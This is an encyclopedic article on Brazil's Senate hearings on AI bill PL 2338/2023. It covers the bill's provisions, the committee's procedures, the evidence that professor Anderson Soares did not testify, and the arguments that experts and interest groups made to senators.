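# Anderson Soares and the Brazilian Senate hearings on AI bill PL 2338/2023

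## The AI bill and the Senate committee that examined it

Anderson Soares is a professor at the Federal University of Goiás (UFG), in central Brazil, and heads its Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence (CEIA). The Brazilian Senate examined PL 2338/2023, a bill to regulate AI, in 2023 and 2024. A computer scientist's evidence would matter because legal scholars drafted the bill and much of it depends on technical questions, such as what counts as an AI system, what a test of accuracy can establish, and how far a developer can explain an output. Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023), the Senate's record of the committee that handled the bill, gives guest lists for 14 hearings. Soares is not on them, but the lists do not cover every meeting.

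PL stands for *projeto de lei*, an ordinary bill. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced this one in May 2023. The Senate passed a rewritten version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

### Where the bill came from

By early 2022 the Senate had several short AI bills before it. *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), Senator Eduardo Gomes's report on the whole group of bills, summarises them article by article. Senator Styvenson Valentim's PL 5051/2019 treated every AI system as an aid to human decision-making and placed civil liability on whoever supervised the system. PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had already passed the Chamber. Its ten articles defined AI, listed principles and left the detailed rules to sector regulators. Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo's PL 872/2021 set out objectives, obligations and guidelines for government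 in six articles.

The Senate joined these three bills on 3 February 2022. Two weeks later, at Gomes's suggestion, Pacheco set up a commission of jurists to draft a substitute text (*substitutivo*) that would replace all three. In *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, Pacheco (2023) names its 18 members and describes them as specialists in civil and digital law. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes wrote its report. The jurists heard more than seventy specialists from civil society, government, universities and companies. They also reviewed 102 written submissions and asked the Senate's legislative consultants to study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. According to minutes from Senado Federal (2022), they approved their report on 1 December 2022. They delivered it to Pacheco five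 days later, and he based his own bill on their draft.

How much the jurists drew on the Chamber's bill is debatable. Fabricio da Mota Alves, one of the 18, told senators in October 2023 that the commission had worked from Bismarck's text and improved it, and that it was a mistake to treat the two as rivals (Senado Federal, *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). That continuity is hard to see in the provisions. Pacheco's bill has 45 articles and includes individual rights, risk classes, fines and a central authority, whereas PL 21/2020 had left the detail to sector regulators.

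### The text of May 2023

Mendes told the same hearing that the bill combines two models of regulation. One gives rights to everyone affected by an AI system. Under article 8, for instance, a person may request an explanation of a decision and must receive it free of charge within fifteen days, a deadline the supplier or operator may extend once. The other classifies AI systems by risk and sets legal duties according to how much harm a system's use could do. Mendes contrasted a spam filter with facial recognition that can put someone in prison.

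Article 4 defines an AI system as a computational system, with varying degrees of autonomy, that infers how to reach a given set of objectives. It does so through machine learning, or through logic and knowledge representation, using data from machines or people. Its outputs are predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a real or virtual environment. Because the definition includes logic, it can cover software that applies rules written by hand as well as software that learns from data. The list of outputs is narrower and does not include generated text or images.

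The same article defines "AI agents" as suppliers and operators, meaning people and organisations, not autonomous software. A supplier develops a system, directly or on commission, to market it or use it in a service under its own name, whether or not it charges. An operator uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, except in personal, non-professional activity. No article exempts research as such, so a university laboratory would count as a supplier if it built a system for the market or for a service under its own name.

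Article 13 requires the supplier to make a preliminary assessment of its system's level of risk before putting it on the market or into service. For a general-purpose system, the assessment must include the uses the supplier indicates for it. If the supplier concludes that the system is not high-risk, it must keep a record of its reasoning. A public authority designated by the executive branch may later reclassify the system and may order an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a documented study of the system's risks to people's rights and the measures against those risks. A supplier that files a false or incomplete preliminary assessment may face a penalty.

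Articles 14 to 16 cover uses that the bill classes as excessive risk and bans or allows only in narrow cases. Public authorities may not score people's social behaviour or personality to decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who gets access to goods, services and public policies. Police may use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only in the cases set out in article 15, such as a search for a missing person, and only if a specific federal law provides for it and a judge authorises it.

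Article 17 lists 14 high-risk purposes, including credit scoring and medical diagnosis, that are permitted but carry extra duties. Article 18 lets the authority add to the lists of excessive-risk and high-risk uses if any one of nine criteria is met, after it consults the public and the relevant sector regulator and analyses the regulatory impact. One criterion is a low degree of explainability, so the authority could in principle have added a great many systems built on large neural networks to either list on the basis of that technical judgement alone.

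**Duties of suppliers and operators.** Article 19 applies at every level of risk. Suppliers and operators must be open about their use of AI, manage data so as to limit discriminatory bias, comply with data-protection law, separate training data from test and validation data, and keep the system secure throughout its life. For high-risk systems article 20 adds:

- documentation of how the system works and of the decisions behind its design;
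- automatic logs of its operation;
- tests of robustness, accuracy, precision and coverage;
- technical measures that make results explainable;
- human supervision by people able to overrule the system or stop it.

Articles 22 to 26 require an algorithmic impact assessment for every high-risk system. The assessors need technical, scientific and legal knowledge as well as functional independence, and they must repeat the assessment throughout the system's life. If harm could be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The supplier or operator then publishes the conclusions, leaving out trade secrets. Under article 21, public bodies must meet further conditions, including holding a public consultation before they use a high-risk system.

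These articles mostly address suppliers and operators together, except for the preliminary assessment, which falls on the supplier alone. Read literally, they would require a hospital that bought a diagnostic tool to document the tool's design decisions, just as the company that built it would have to. The text that the senators received therefore did not settle which duties each party in the chain should carry.

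Article 27 of the bill requires a supplier or operator that causes damage to repair it in full, regardless of how autonomous the system was. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, liability is strict, so the victim does not have to prove fault, and each party is liable in proportion to its part in the damage. For other systems, the supplier or operator is presumed to be at fault and has to prove otherwise. Article 28 releases those who can show that they did not circulate, use or profit from the system, or that the damage came solely from the victim, a third party or an external chance event. Article 29 preserves consumers' existing protection. Separately from damages, article 36 allows fines of up to 50 million reais per infraction, capped for companies at 2% of their group's revenue in Brazil.

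Articles 38 to 41 let the authority approve a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a product is tested under relaxed rules. An applicant must describe the innovation, its expected benefits and a plan for ending the trial. The articles leave the procedure to later regulation and do not list the duties that the authority may relax. Participants remain liable for any damage to third parties, so a startup would have gained only administrative relief. Article 32 allows lighter conditions for small businesses and startups, and article 42 lets research institutions, among others, mine copyrighted works for text and data within set limits.

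### How the committee worked

On 15 August 2023 the Senate approved Pacheco's request for a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, with 13 full members, 13 alternates and 120 days to examine his bill and the related ones. It first met the next day. Senado Federal's *1ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), the transcript of that meeting, records that the members elected Carlos Viana, of Minas Gerais, as president and Marcos Pontes, of São Paulo, an astronaut and former science minister, as vice-president. Gomes, of Tocantins, became rapporteur, the legislator who writes the committee's report and the substitute text.

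All three officers spoke of balancing rights with innovation, whereas Pacheco, in the bill's justification, had denied any trade-off between protecting rights and creating economic value. Viana plainly thought there could be one. At the second meeting, on 12 September, he said that the jurists' contribution must not override growth and the development of new fields, and that he did not want developers to feel so constrained that they left Brazil. Pontes went further and asked his colleagues to remove the precautionary principle from the work plan's item on innovation, arguing that Brazil might restrict something another country allowed and then end up importing it. Gomes accepted Pontes's changes and added a topic of his own, the design of the regulatory system, according to Senado Federal's *2ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

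The work plan, printed in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2023), set aside about 90 days for hearings and written contributions and 15 days for the rapporteur's report. It also provided for meetings with specialists and interested parties. The committee did not meet this timetable, and the Senate extended its term five times.

To invite specialists to a hearing, a senator filed a formal request stating the subject and usually the proposed guests, and the committee voted on it. For example, a request by Pontes in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) cites article 93 of the Senate's rules and lists Ana Bialer first among its proposed guests. She spoke on 1 July 2024. Other senators could ask to add guests to a hearing the committee had already approved, and five of them filed six such requests in the last week of June 2024. An invited organization could send someone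 in place of its president.

At the first hearing, on 17 October 2023, Pontes gave each guest about ten minutes to speak, in person or by video, before questions. Members of the public could send questions through the Senate's website or by telephone. All five guests had sat on the commission of jurists. On 18 October, four computing researchers from universities and the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing discussed AI's impact on the academic sector. The next day's programme included the types of AI and how developers model them.

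Organisations could also write to the Senate without an invitation, and senators did not question them about their letters. In April 2024, arts, press and lawyers' organisations asked for provisions protecting creators and performers in a letter published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024). The competition-law institute Ibrac sent a contribution the same month. Such documents appear in the bill's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), and not in the lists of hearing guests, so an organisation missing from those lists may still have sent one.

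Senators filed all the amendments, which are formal proposals to change the bill's text. Gomes had to recommend that the committee accept each one, accept it in part or reject it. Pontes filed the first, a complete alternative bill in 22 articles, on 28 November 2023. The numbering had reached 198 by the time the committee voted, and another 45 amendments followed on the Senate floor. In one of these, Senator Esperidião Amin pointed out that many AI systems, such as those that control fuel injection in cars, have no bearing on people. Gomes recommended rejecting it, and it lapsed when the Senate approved the substitute text.

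These routes leave different evidence. A transcript records who made an argument and when, but an amendment names only the senator who filed it. An outside specialist could have suggested its wording without appearing anywhere in the official papers.

### Dates to the Senate vote

- **3 May 2023:** Pacheco files PL 2338/2023.
- **15 August 2023:** The Senate creates the CTIA.
- **17 October to 1 November 2023:** The committee holds ten hearings.
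- **24 April 2024:** Gomes presents a preliminary report.
- **7 June 2024:** Gomes files his report with a substitute text.
- **1 to 3 July 2024:** The committee holds three more hearings.
- **4 September 2024:** The committee holds its last hearing.
- **5 December 2024:** The committee approves the substitute text.
- **10 December 2024:** The Senate approves it.

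## What the record shows about Soares

The official transcripts checked so far contain no testimony from Soares. Several sets of names have not yet been checked, including the specialists who advised the commission of jurists in 2022. There is currently no basis for attributing any argument made in the Senate to him.

### His work in Goiás

Much of what follows about Soares's career comes from an interview in O Popular, a newspaper in Goiânia, the capital of Goiás. The article is undated, but it treats a federal law of late March 2021 as new, so it probably appeared soon afterwards. By then CEIA had 250 researchers under contract and had attracted about 40 million reais in investment, 70% of it from companies outside Goiás. Soares said many of these companies had set up in the state to be closer to CEIA.

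UFG had also started Brazil's first undergraduate degree in AI, in 2020. Its 40 students worked on technology projects from their first year and received grants of 600 to 3,000 reais. Companies paid for the grants, and Soares thought this important because it left UFG free to support courses that could not raise such money.

The science ministry had recently nominated Soares and five other Brazilian researchers to the data governance group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative linked to the OECD. The group was to recommend good practice for AI systems and had already held three rounds of discussions. His two-year term would have ended in 2023, around the time the Senate created the CTIA.

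Marcos Pontes was science minister in 2021, so he may have known of Soares's work when he was choosing guests for the CTIA, but the nomination does not itself connect Soares with the bill. A more recent honour does not connect him with it either. *Professor da UFG é o mais influente em Inteligência Artificial do Brasil*, a 2026 news item from Brasil Escola, reports that Soares was selected as the most influential person in Brazilian AI, but this was well after the Senate had voted.

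### The 14 hearings

The fullest list of speakers is in Ana Luíza Gomes's master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, *A Construção da Governança Algorítmica no Brasil* (2026). She analysed 299 pages of official transcripts from CTIA meetings 5 to 14, 17 to 19 and 22. She lists 104 participants and counts 89 as outside guests. Nearly all the others are senators or deputies.

Anderson Soares is not among the 104 people on the list. Number 19 is a different Soares, Bruno Jorge Soares, who is a manager at the Brazilian Agency for Industrial Development (ABDI). Nobody on the list gives UFG or CEIA as their institution.

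Senators heard from academic computer scientists, including Marcelo Finger and André Carvalho of the University of São Paulo (USP) and Lisandro Granville of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul. The list classes 20 people as professors, six of them at USP. Ana Luíza Gomes argues that a technical and institutional elite dominated the hearings, and by her count only 4.8% of participants spoke for Indigenous people, Black people, workers or artists. If she is right, a shortage of experts does not explain why Soares was missing.

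However, her list omits six of the 54 guests named in the Senate's official results for seven of the hearings. One is Felipe França of the trade group Conselho Digital, who appears in Senado Federal's *Resultado da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). The other five were the only guests at the September 2024 hearing on self-regulation. They appear in both Senado Federal's *Resultado da 22ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) and the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The dissertation also wrongly describes Senator Eduardo Gomes as president of the commission of jurists.

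The dissertation alone is fairly weak evidence that someone did not speak, but the Senate's record of the committee also has guest lists for the same 14 hearings, and Soares is not on those either. The seven official results are a further check, and they include hearings on all four disputed subjects.

The hearing on definitions took place on 19 October 2023. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 7ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023) lists eight guests, including Finger and Carvalho. Carvalho stood in for the president of the Brazilian Computer Society, so computer science had a formal representative there.

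Two of the hearings dealt with research. The one on the academic sector on 18 October, covered in Senado Federal's *Resultado da 6ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023), was the closest to Soares's own job, but he did not speak at it. A week later the committee discussed innovation, competitiveness, training and jobs, all of which he had talked about in 2021. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 10ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023) again lists eight guests, including a USP professor, the head of a technology industry association and a director of the company Senno, but not Soares.

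The committee discussed risk classes with seven guests on 1 July 2024. Two days later it discussed the duties for high-risk systems, including algorithmic impact assessments. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 19ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists 11 guests, including the chief executives of two startups, a Google manager and the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat. The only professor among them came from a medical faculty.

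Soares is also not among the six names that Senado Federal's *Resultado da 9ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023) lists for a hearing on models of regulation and regulatory sandboxes. He is not among the nine names that its *Resultado da 18ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists for a general hearing on the bill.

### Other meetings and documents

The committee approved the substitute text at its 24th meeting, on 5 December 2024 (Senado Federal, *Resultado da 24ª Reunião da CTIA*, 2024). The guest lists therefore don't cover ten of the 24 meetings. The committee seems to have used those ten for its own business, such as electing officers and approving the work plan, and outside specialists would not normally speak at them.

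Three of the ten meetings took place in June and July 2024, when the committee was holding extra hearings and revising the text. On 18 June two senators asked for more time to study the rapporteur's report, and the committee approved Pontes's request for further hearings, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). On 4 July the rapporteur read out a supplement to his report, the only business listed in Senado Federal's *Resultado da 20ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). On 9 July the committee postponed its decision, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 21ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). None of the three documents lists an outside speaker.

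Soares could still have contributed in other ways. These sets of names remain unchecked:

- The senators' requests for hearings, which may name people who never spoke. The likeliest place to find him is Pontes's request for the hearing on universities, which was on the agenda on 20 September 2023, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 3ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023). His name there would show that a senator wanted to hear him, but not what he thought of the bill.
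- The speakers in the Senate's plenary debate of 11 June 2024, which took place outside the committee.
- The written contributions of April and May 2024, some of which appear in minutes from Senado Federal. UFG or CEIA could have sent one.
- The specialists whom the commission of jurists heard in 2022.
- The speakers at the Chamber of Deputies' hearings. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a group that works on data protection, counts 12 of them between 20 May and 30 September 2025.

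The gap in the record of the 2022 hearings is probably the most important of these. The jurists had not yet finished their draft, so a specialist who persuaded them could have affected the definition of AI or the list of high-risk uses more than someone who spoke to the senators for ten minutes a year later. The Chamber's hearings matter less here because they came after the Senate had approved its text.

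On 8 October 2025 the Senate's science committee held a hearing on Brazil's national AI strategy, including training, computing infrastructure and Brazilian language models. The subject suited Soares well, but he was not among the eight speakers the chair introduced, according to Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática* (2025). Four of the eight, including Carvalho, had already spoken at the CTIA's hearings.

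### What he said in 2021

Soares gave his interview to O Popular about two years before Pacheco filed the bill. Of the four subjects that senators later disputed, he touched only on research and startups, mostly by discussing data and money. He did not discuss risk classes, the legal definition of AI or developers' duties.

Soares was most specific about access to data. He expected the GPAI group might recommend changes to Law 14.129, the new federal law on digital government. President Jair Bolsonaro had vetoed a paragraph of the law that introduced charges for using public data, according to the newspaper. Soares said the mechanism made it unworkable in practice to offer products that rely on public data. He presumably meant the charges, but the article's wording could also refer to the veto.

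Soares had a related worry about copyright. Training an algorithm takes a great deal of data, he argued, and some of it is in works that other people control. In his view, copyright holders do not own the data in a product, but they can still make it harder for others to use the data digitally. He looked to international coordination for a solution. The GPAI group would assess the benefits and risks of differences between countries' rules, then identify the legal instruments and organisations best suited to bringing the rules closer together.

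The text and data mining provision in Pacheco's bill later addressed part of this problem. The provision is not evidence of Soares's influence, because the jurists could draw on foreign rules, including similar exceptions the European Union had adopted in 2019.

Soares said that the world was going through a new industrial revolution that would destroy many jobs and create others, and that Brazil needed policies to deal with this. He gave the example of bus fare collectors who were replaced by electronic turnstiles, and asked whether anyone had bothered to retrain them. He also described a "colossal" shortage of technology professionals in a country with high unemployment, which helps explain why he emphasized the new degree so much.

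He said less about public research funding. The model he described relied on companies, and he did not ask for a national research fund or for lighter rules for startups. That model would have made CEIA a useful test of the bill's definition of a supplier. If a company paid CEIA to build a system and then sold it under its own brand, the company would presumably be the supplier. The university's obligations are much less clear, for instance if the company needed records of design decisions that only CEIA's researchers could provide. The head of such a centre could have told the senators how these contracts divide the work in practice.

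Goiás now has its own AI law, and Soares's position makes him an obvious person for the state to have consulted, but it is not yet known whether he had any part in it. His interviews since 2021 have also not been checked. He may have commented in them on the Senate's bill, including the three subjects he did not raise with O Popular.

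## What researchers, companies and rights groups told the senators

Four hearings between 19 and 26 October 2023 covered definitions, risk classes, developers' duties, and research and startups. Most of the bill's critics accepted that Brazil needed an AI law, but they thought Pacheco's text covered too much. Many warned that it would hold back Brazilian companies but gave little evidence.

### What counts as AI

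The committee discussed definitions on 19 October, but two of the academics it invited hardly touched on the bill's wording. The transcript, Senado Federal's *7ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), shows that Marcelo Finger of USP mainly argued against bans. He said Italy had banned ChatGPT and then had to back down. He preferred the deal that ended the Hollywood writers' strike, which lets both sides use AI on agreed terms. For example, a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated draft pays as if the writer had produced it. Finger also works on detecting respiratory disease from people's voices, and he did not want such techniques used outside treatment. His position is quite close to the bill's approach, which restricts particular uses and does not ban any program.

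Diogo Cortiz, who coordinates a graduate programme at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, wanted regulation to start with transparency. He cited a new index that rated ten leading language models on more than a hundred indicators, and said none scored as high as six. He said researchers already had evidence of bias, but many other effects were still unpredictable. Neither he nor Finger discussed whether article 4 would cover ordinary software.

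Gustavo Zaniboni, who represented govDADOS, an association concerned with how public bodies manage personal data, described three ways of screening job applicants. The first program looks for keywords in a CV and applies fixed rules. The second uses AI to interpret the CV but then calculates an ordinary score. In the third, a model trained on data decides who goes through to the next round. The applicant faces the same kind of decision each time, but Zaniboni thought the keyword program involved no AI. A company could therefore avoid the law by choosing an older method, even if that method was worse for applicants.

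This is a good argument against regulating a technique, but Zaniboni may have underestimated how much the definition covers. Because article 4 also includes logic-based systems, a court could apply it to handwritten screening rules. The company then couldn't avoid the law, but the law would also apply to a lot of ordinary software.

On 25 October, Demi Getschko, who heads NIC.br, the organisation that runs Brazil's internet domain, suggested a narrower test. He said that AI modifies itself as it learns, and that he would not really call a fixed algorithm AI if it always gives the same output for the same input. He pointed out in Senado Federal's *10ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) that Brazilian banks had read customers' fingerprints for 30 years, which does not necessarily require AI. As a legal definition, his test would leave out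 too much, because developers often freeze a neural network after training it and before selling it, and a frozen network can also give the same output for the same input every time.

André Lucas Fernandes, a lawyer who directs IP.rec, a research institute in Recife, had defended the definition on 19 October. He said scientists could go on arguing about what AI is, because the law needed only a working definition. He admitted the term was very broad, but he thought the law should apply when a system affects a person, not when it counts cattle or predicts the climate. But Article 4 contains no such limit, and Senator Amin's later amendment about fuel injection raised much the same problem.

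### Which uses are high-risk

Speakers heavily criticized the list of high-risk purposes on 26 October. Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a law professor at USP, said that risk belongs to an activity, not to the area where it takes place. Adriana Rollo of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence (I2AI) gave an example, recorded in Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). A Brazilian startup had built a system that reads test results and doctors' reports to shorten the wait between a breast cancer diagnosis and treatment. It does not diagnose anyone, so Rollo put its risk at zero, but she said the bill would still treat it as high-risk simply because it was in health care.

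Zero is surely too low, because a patient could lose valuable time if the system overlooked an urgent report. But it would be reasonable to set lighter requirements for this system than for one that makes the diagnosis. Fernando Malerbi of the Brazilian Diabetes Society had made a similar distinction a week earlier. He said an app that misjudges the nutrients in a plate of food is less dangerous than one that misses an eye disease that can cause blindness, and he wanted the rules to reflect this.

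Zaniboni applied the same reasoning to biometrics. In his view, a phone that recognises its owner poses no risk, whereas a camera network that monitors the whole population poses an extreme one. He complained that the bill classified biometrics as high-risk in advance, whatever its purpose. This was only partly fair, because Pacheco's text had separate, stricter rules for continuous police surveillance in public spaces. The complaint applies mainly to harmless uses such as the phone.

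Leonardo Parentoni, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, wanted the rules to depend on how far a system replaces human decisions. If a phone assistant recommends a restaurant that has paid for the recommendation, the user still chooses where to eat, so he saw no reason for the law to intervene, but he viewed surgical robots differently. He also argued that AI need not always outperform people. He would rather send a bomb-disposal robot that succeeds 50% or 60% of the time than a human expert who succeeds 90% of the time, because a failure would destroy only a machine.

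The weak point in Parentoni's scheme is its assumption that people properly check what a machine recommends. Luciano Vieira de Araújo of USP had told the committee the day before that human supervision could create a false sense of security, because reviewers get tired, have biases of their own and cannot keep up with the volume of decisions. Araújo was criticising the bill, but his point also applies to Parentoni's scheme. If the law did not cover systems that only make recommendations, it would not cover one that advises a bank to refuse a loan, even if the bank's staff nearly always follow the advice.

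**Rules for each sector.** Caroline Tauk, a federal judge, had helped write PL 21/2020, which left the detailed rules to each sector. She told the senators on 25 October that she and the other drafters had never meant to rush into regulation. The courts already had their own rules, in a 2020 resolution of the National Council of Justice. According to Tauk, Brazilian courts were using 64 AI systems, most of which sorted or grouped cases or checked whether a tax claim had expired. She said none had produced algorithmic discrimination.

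Tauk cited a study that she and colleagues had just completed at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a university and research institution. It compared the courts' systems with the 2020 resolution and found no discrimination but a lack of transparency. The lack of transparency weakens her argument, because the courts had been under their own rules for three years and their systems were still not clear enough, which also makes discrimination harder to detect. Her example makes a stronger case for classifying systems by use, since a program that groups similar lawsuits plainly needs fewer safeguards than one that suggests a verdict. Bliacheriene went further and asked the Senate to remove the courts from the high-risk list altogether, although she also supported "robot judges" for a few specific kinds of case.

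Miriam Wimmer, a director of the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), thought Brazil should combine central and sectoral regulation rather than choose between them. In Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), the transcript for 24 October, she proposed a central authority to interpret the law while sector regulators wrote rules for their own fields. The regulators would meet in a permanent forum, and a council would represent the public. She said Brazil's general data protection law already worked in a similar way. Wimmer had an interest in the outcome because she was offering her own agency as the central authority, a role for which she said it would need more independence.

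Pontes, who was chairing, doubted that one agency could understand every sector, and preferred a council of existing regulators. Cynthia Picolo, director of the research organisation Lapin, answered on 26 October that a coordinating body would not take powers away from sector regulators, and that without one companies would face a patchwork of rules. She added that an assessment under way for UNESCO, which Lapin was supporting, had already found fragmentation.

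Some rights groups thought the bill was too lenient. Fernanda Rodrigues, research coordinator at the Institute for Research on Internet and Society (Iris), wanted to ban predictive policing and facial recognition for public security. She argued that Brazilian policing was structurally racist and that these tools would make it worse. A coalition to which Iris belongs also wanted to ban autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and credit scoring, which Pacheco's text allowed.

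Rodrigues referred to many studies of these harms but gave no error rates. Zaniboni, who did not support the bill's risk list, had explained one way they can arise. If a nursing course has mostly admitted women, an AI system trained on its past decisions will probably also admit mostly women, even when the data are accurate. Correcting the data would not solve this, so he thought an ethics committee should sometimes ask whether to automate the process at all.

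### What developers would have to do

Supporters and critics of the bill agreed that its two categories of AI agent, supplier and operator, were too few. Fernandes thought this was a bigger problem than the definition of AI. Zaniboni said one product might involve people who invent an algorithm, train a model, refine it, prepare its inputs or build the final application. Carlos Affonso Souza, speaking for the internet association Abranet on 26 October, asked where the makers of GPT or Llama would fit. These companies build general models that others adapt for many products. Zaniboni wanted the law to put responsibility mainly on whoever makes the finished system, so that developers of general models could work with less worry.

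Rollo was most concerned about liability. She said a developer who had sold a system and left the business could still be fully responsible for what others did with it. Under Brazilian law, a knife manufacturer is not liable when someone uses its knife in an attack, and she thought the same rule should apply to AI developers.

The bill was less harsh than this suggests, because it made liability proportional and excluded damage caused solely by a third party. The knife manufacturer would probably have escaped liability under those rules. Fernandes had the opposite worry, that the bill's exceptions could make strict liability meaningless in practice. Rollo had a better case on contracts between companies. She questioned why a business customer should get protection similar to a consumer's when it may be stronger than its small AI supplier.

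Zaniboni told the senators that suppliers could open an AI system to audit and describe how it worked as a whole, but could not explain each result. He showed them mistakes made by a simple neural network that read handwritten digits. It was right 97.7% of the time, often on much messier examples, but it misread a fairly clear six, and as a developer he could not explain why. He said that if suppliers could explain every result, they would write an ordinary program instead, because it would be cheaper. He recommended copying aviation, where regulators require a rigorous development process and revise it after a crash.

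He overstated the problem, because some machine learning models, such as small decision trees, are easy to interpret. But his objection was serious for large neural networks. The bill required explainable results from high-risk systems but didn't specify how complete the explanations had to be.

Estela Aranha, an adviser at the Ministry of Justice who had sat on the commission of jurists, replied with the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Senado Federal's transcript of 26 October. She said the FDA asks detailed questions about medical devices that use AI, even though the United States is often cited as a country with light regulation. The agency asks where the training data came from and whom they represent, whether the device performs as well in real clinical conditions as it did in the studies, and when a human must supervise it. A company can answer these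 questions without explaining every output. Fernandes had likewise said that developers already document their work as good practice because it helps them correct errors.

Aranha's example does not settle the argument for Pacheco's bill, because the FDA regulates one sector and supporters of sectoral rules could cite it too. Affonso Parga Nina, head of the technology industry association Brasscom, had already said that Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, could deal with new medicines developed using AI.

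Tauk said that most AI systems in courts and companies have closed source code. She thought the bill was right to protect trade secrets, but she did not want companies to hide behind them. She said a company that claimed secrecy should have to prove it had kept the information secret, and should still disclose the system's purpose and risks. Officials who saw further details should have to keep them confidential.

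Ana Amelia Menna Barreto of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers took a harder line, arguing that an order to open a company's "black box" would be either unlawful or useless, because the algorithm keeps changing. Her argument had little force against the impact assessments, since the bill let companies leave trade secrets out of the published conclusions. Cortiz had found that companies may disclose little voluntarily. Meta told him that it had trained an image model on public Instagram pictures, but refused to say what other data it had used when he asked.

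Speakers disagreed less about impact assessments than the wider argument might suggest. Even Rollo included them among the things that regulation should encourage. Rodrigues wanted them to be more than a checklist for companies, with a thorough study before a system reaches the market and monitoring afterwards. Picolo went further, asking that assessments report energy use, equipment and the location of data, and that the regulator be able to limit the natural resources that AI systems consume. Her example was a data centre under construction in Uruguay that would use up to 7.6 million litres of water on a summer day, as much as 55,000 people use.

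On 25 October, Time'i Awaete-Assurini, an Indigenous leader from the Xingu region, described mining on Indigenous land to supply digital technology. He also asked what protection his people would have from systems that monitor them.

The bill also created duties for systems that were not high-risk. Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, the competition-law institute, supported classifying systems by risk but pointed out that the bill gave people the same rights at every level without explaining how to adapt them. Aranha replied that the rights were general but that a company's duties would depend on the effect of its system. If an algorithm sets a worker's pay, for example, the worker must be able to find out how much a job will pay. This is sensible, but Mattiuzzo was asking for the text to make it clear, and a small company reading the bill could not have relied on Aranha's interpretation.

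### Research, startups and the cost of complying

Parga Nina made the best-known kind of complaint about the bill on 25 October, saying that Brazil could not risk putting on the "handbrake". He cited figures from Brasscom, which expected companies to invest more than 660 billion reais in digital transformation between 2023 and 2026, including about 70 billion in AI, and estimated that Brazil needed to train at least 20,000 people a year in AI. These figures show that the market was large and growing, but they don't measure how much of it the bill would have put at risk.

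He also warned against making a regulator examine every educational application before it reached the market. The bill did not require this, since suppliers would make the preliminary assessment themselves.

The most specific example came from a university. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Araújo described a free course on Brazil's new public procurement law, with more than 25,000 people enrolled from 51% of the country's municipalities. Their knowledge varied widely, so his team was working on AI tools to help the weaker students catch up. Araújo believed that the bill would class these tools as high-risk because they were educational, and that the volunteer professors would probably give up rather than face strict liability. He did not estimate how much time or money compliance would take, and nobody had yet left the project. Still, his example shows a gap in the bill, because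 article 32 allowed lighter conditions for startups and small businesses but not for public universities.

Araújo objected to article 10, which excused a system from human review only if review was provably impossible. He explained that an engineer would usually have to say review was possible, even if it cost far too much and achieved very little.

André Carvalho, speaking for the Brazilian Computer Society on 19 October, was more worried about people and money. He cited an index that ranked Brazil 35th in the world for AI overall and 21st for talent. USP had ranked fifth among universities for top AI researchers in 2017, but it had only about 60 of them, and Brazil was losing both graduates and professors to other countries. Carvalho feared that Brazil might end up with excellent regulation and hardly any AI. Brazil had these problems before the bill existed, so his evidence cannot show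 that regulation caused them.

André Queiroz de Andrade, a director of Senno who had founded two AI companies, asked for better technical education and for open public data, including health records in a format usable for machine learning. He also wanted Brazil to process its own rare earth minerals to gain some bargaining power with chip makers. He did not mention compliance costs. His request for data resembles what Soares had said in 2021, and a lighter version of Pacheco's bill would not have met it.

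The supporters of firm rules had no better evidence about innovation than their opponents. Rodrigues called the choice between innovation and regulation false, arguing that clear duties give companies legal certainty. Nina da Hora, a computing specialist who directs the Instituto da Hora, described the claim that regulation would paralyse science as misinformation. Mattiuzzo said that seat belts had also imposed costs on car makers and that people now accept them. None of them compared investment or new companies in countries with and without such rules. Rodrigues made a stronger argument about harm. Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the National Council of the Public Prosecutor's Office, had asked at the same hearing whether Brazil should wait for damage before legislating, and she answered that some harms had already happened.

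Regulatory sandboxes might have reduced the cost of trying something new, but opinions varied. The ANPD was already consulting the public about a sandbox, initially for generative AI. Araújo expected the approval process to be slow and bureaucratic. Picolo cited sandboxes as proof that the bill encouraged innovation, though they offered only administrative relief. Fernandes supported the bill but called its sandbox provisions timid.

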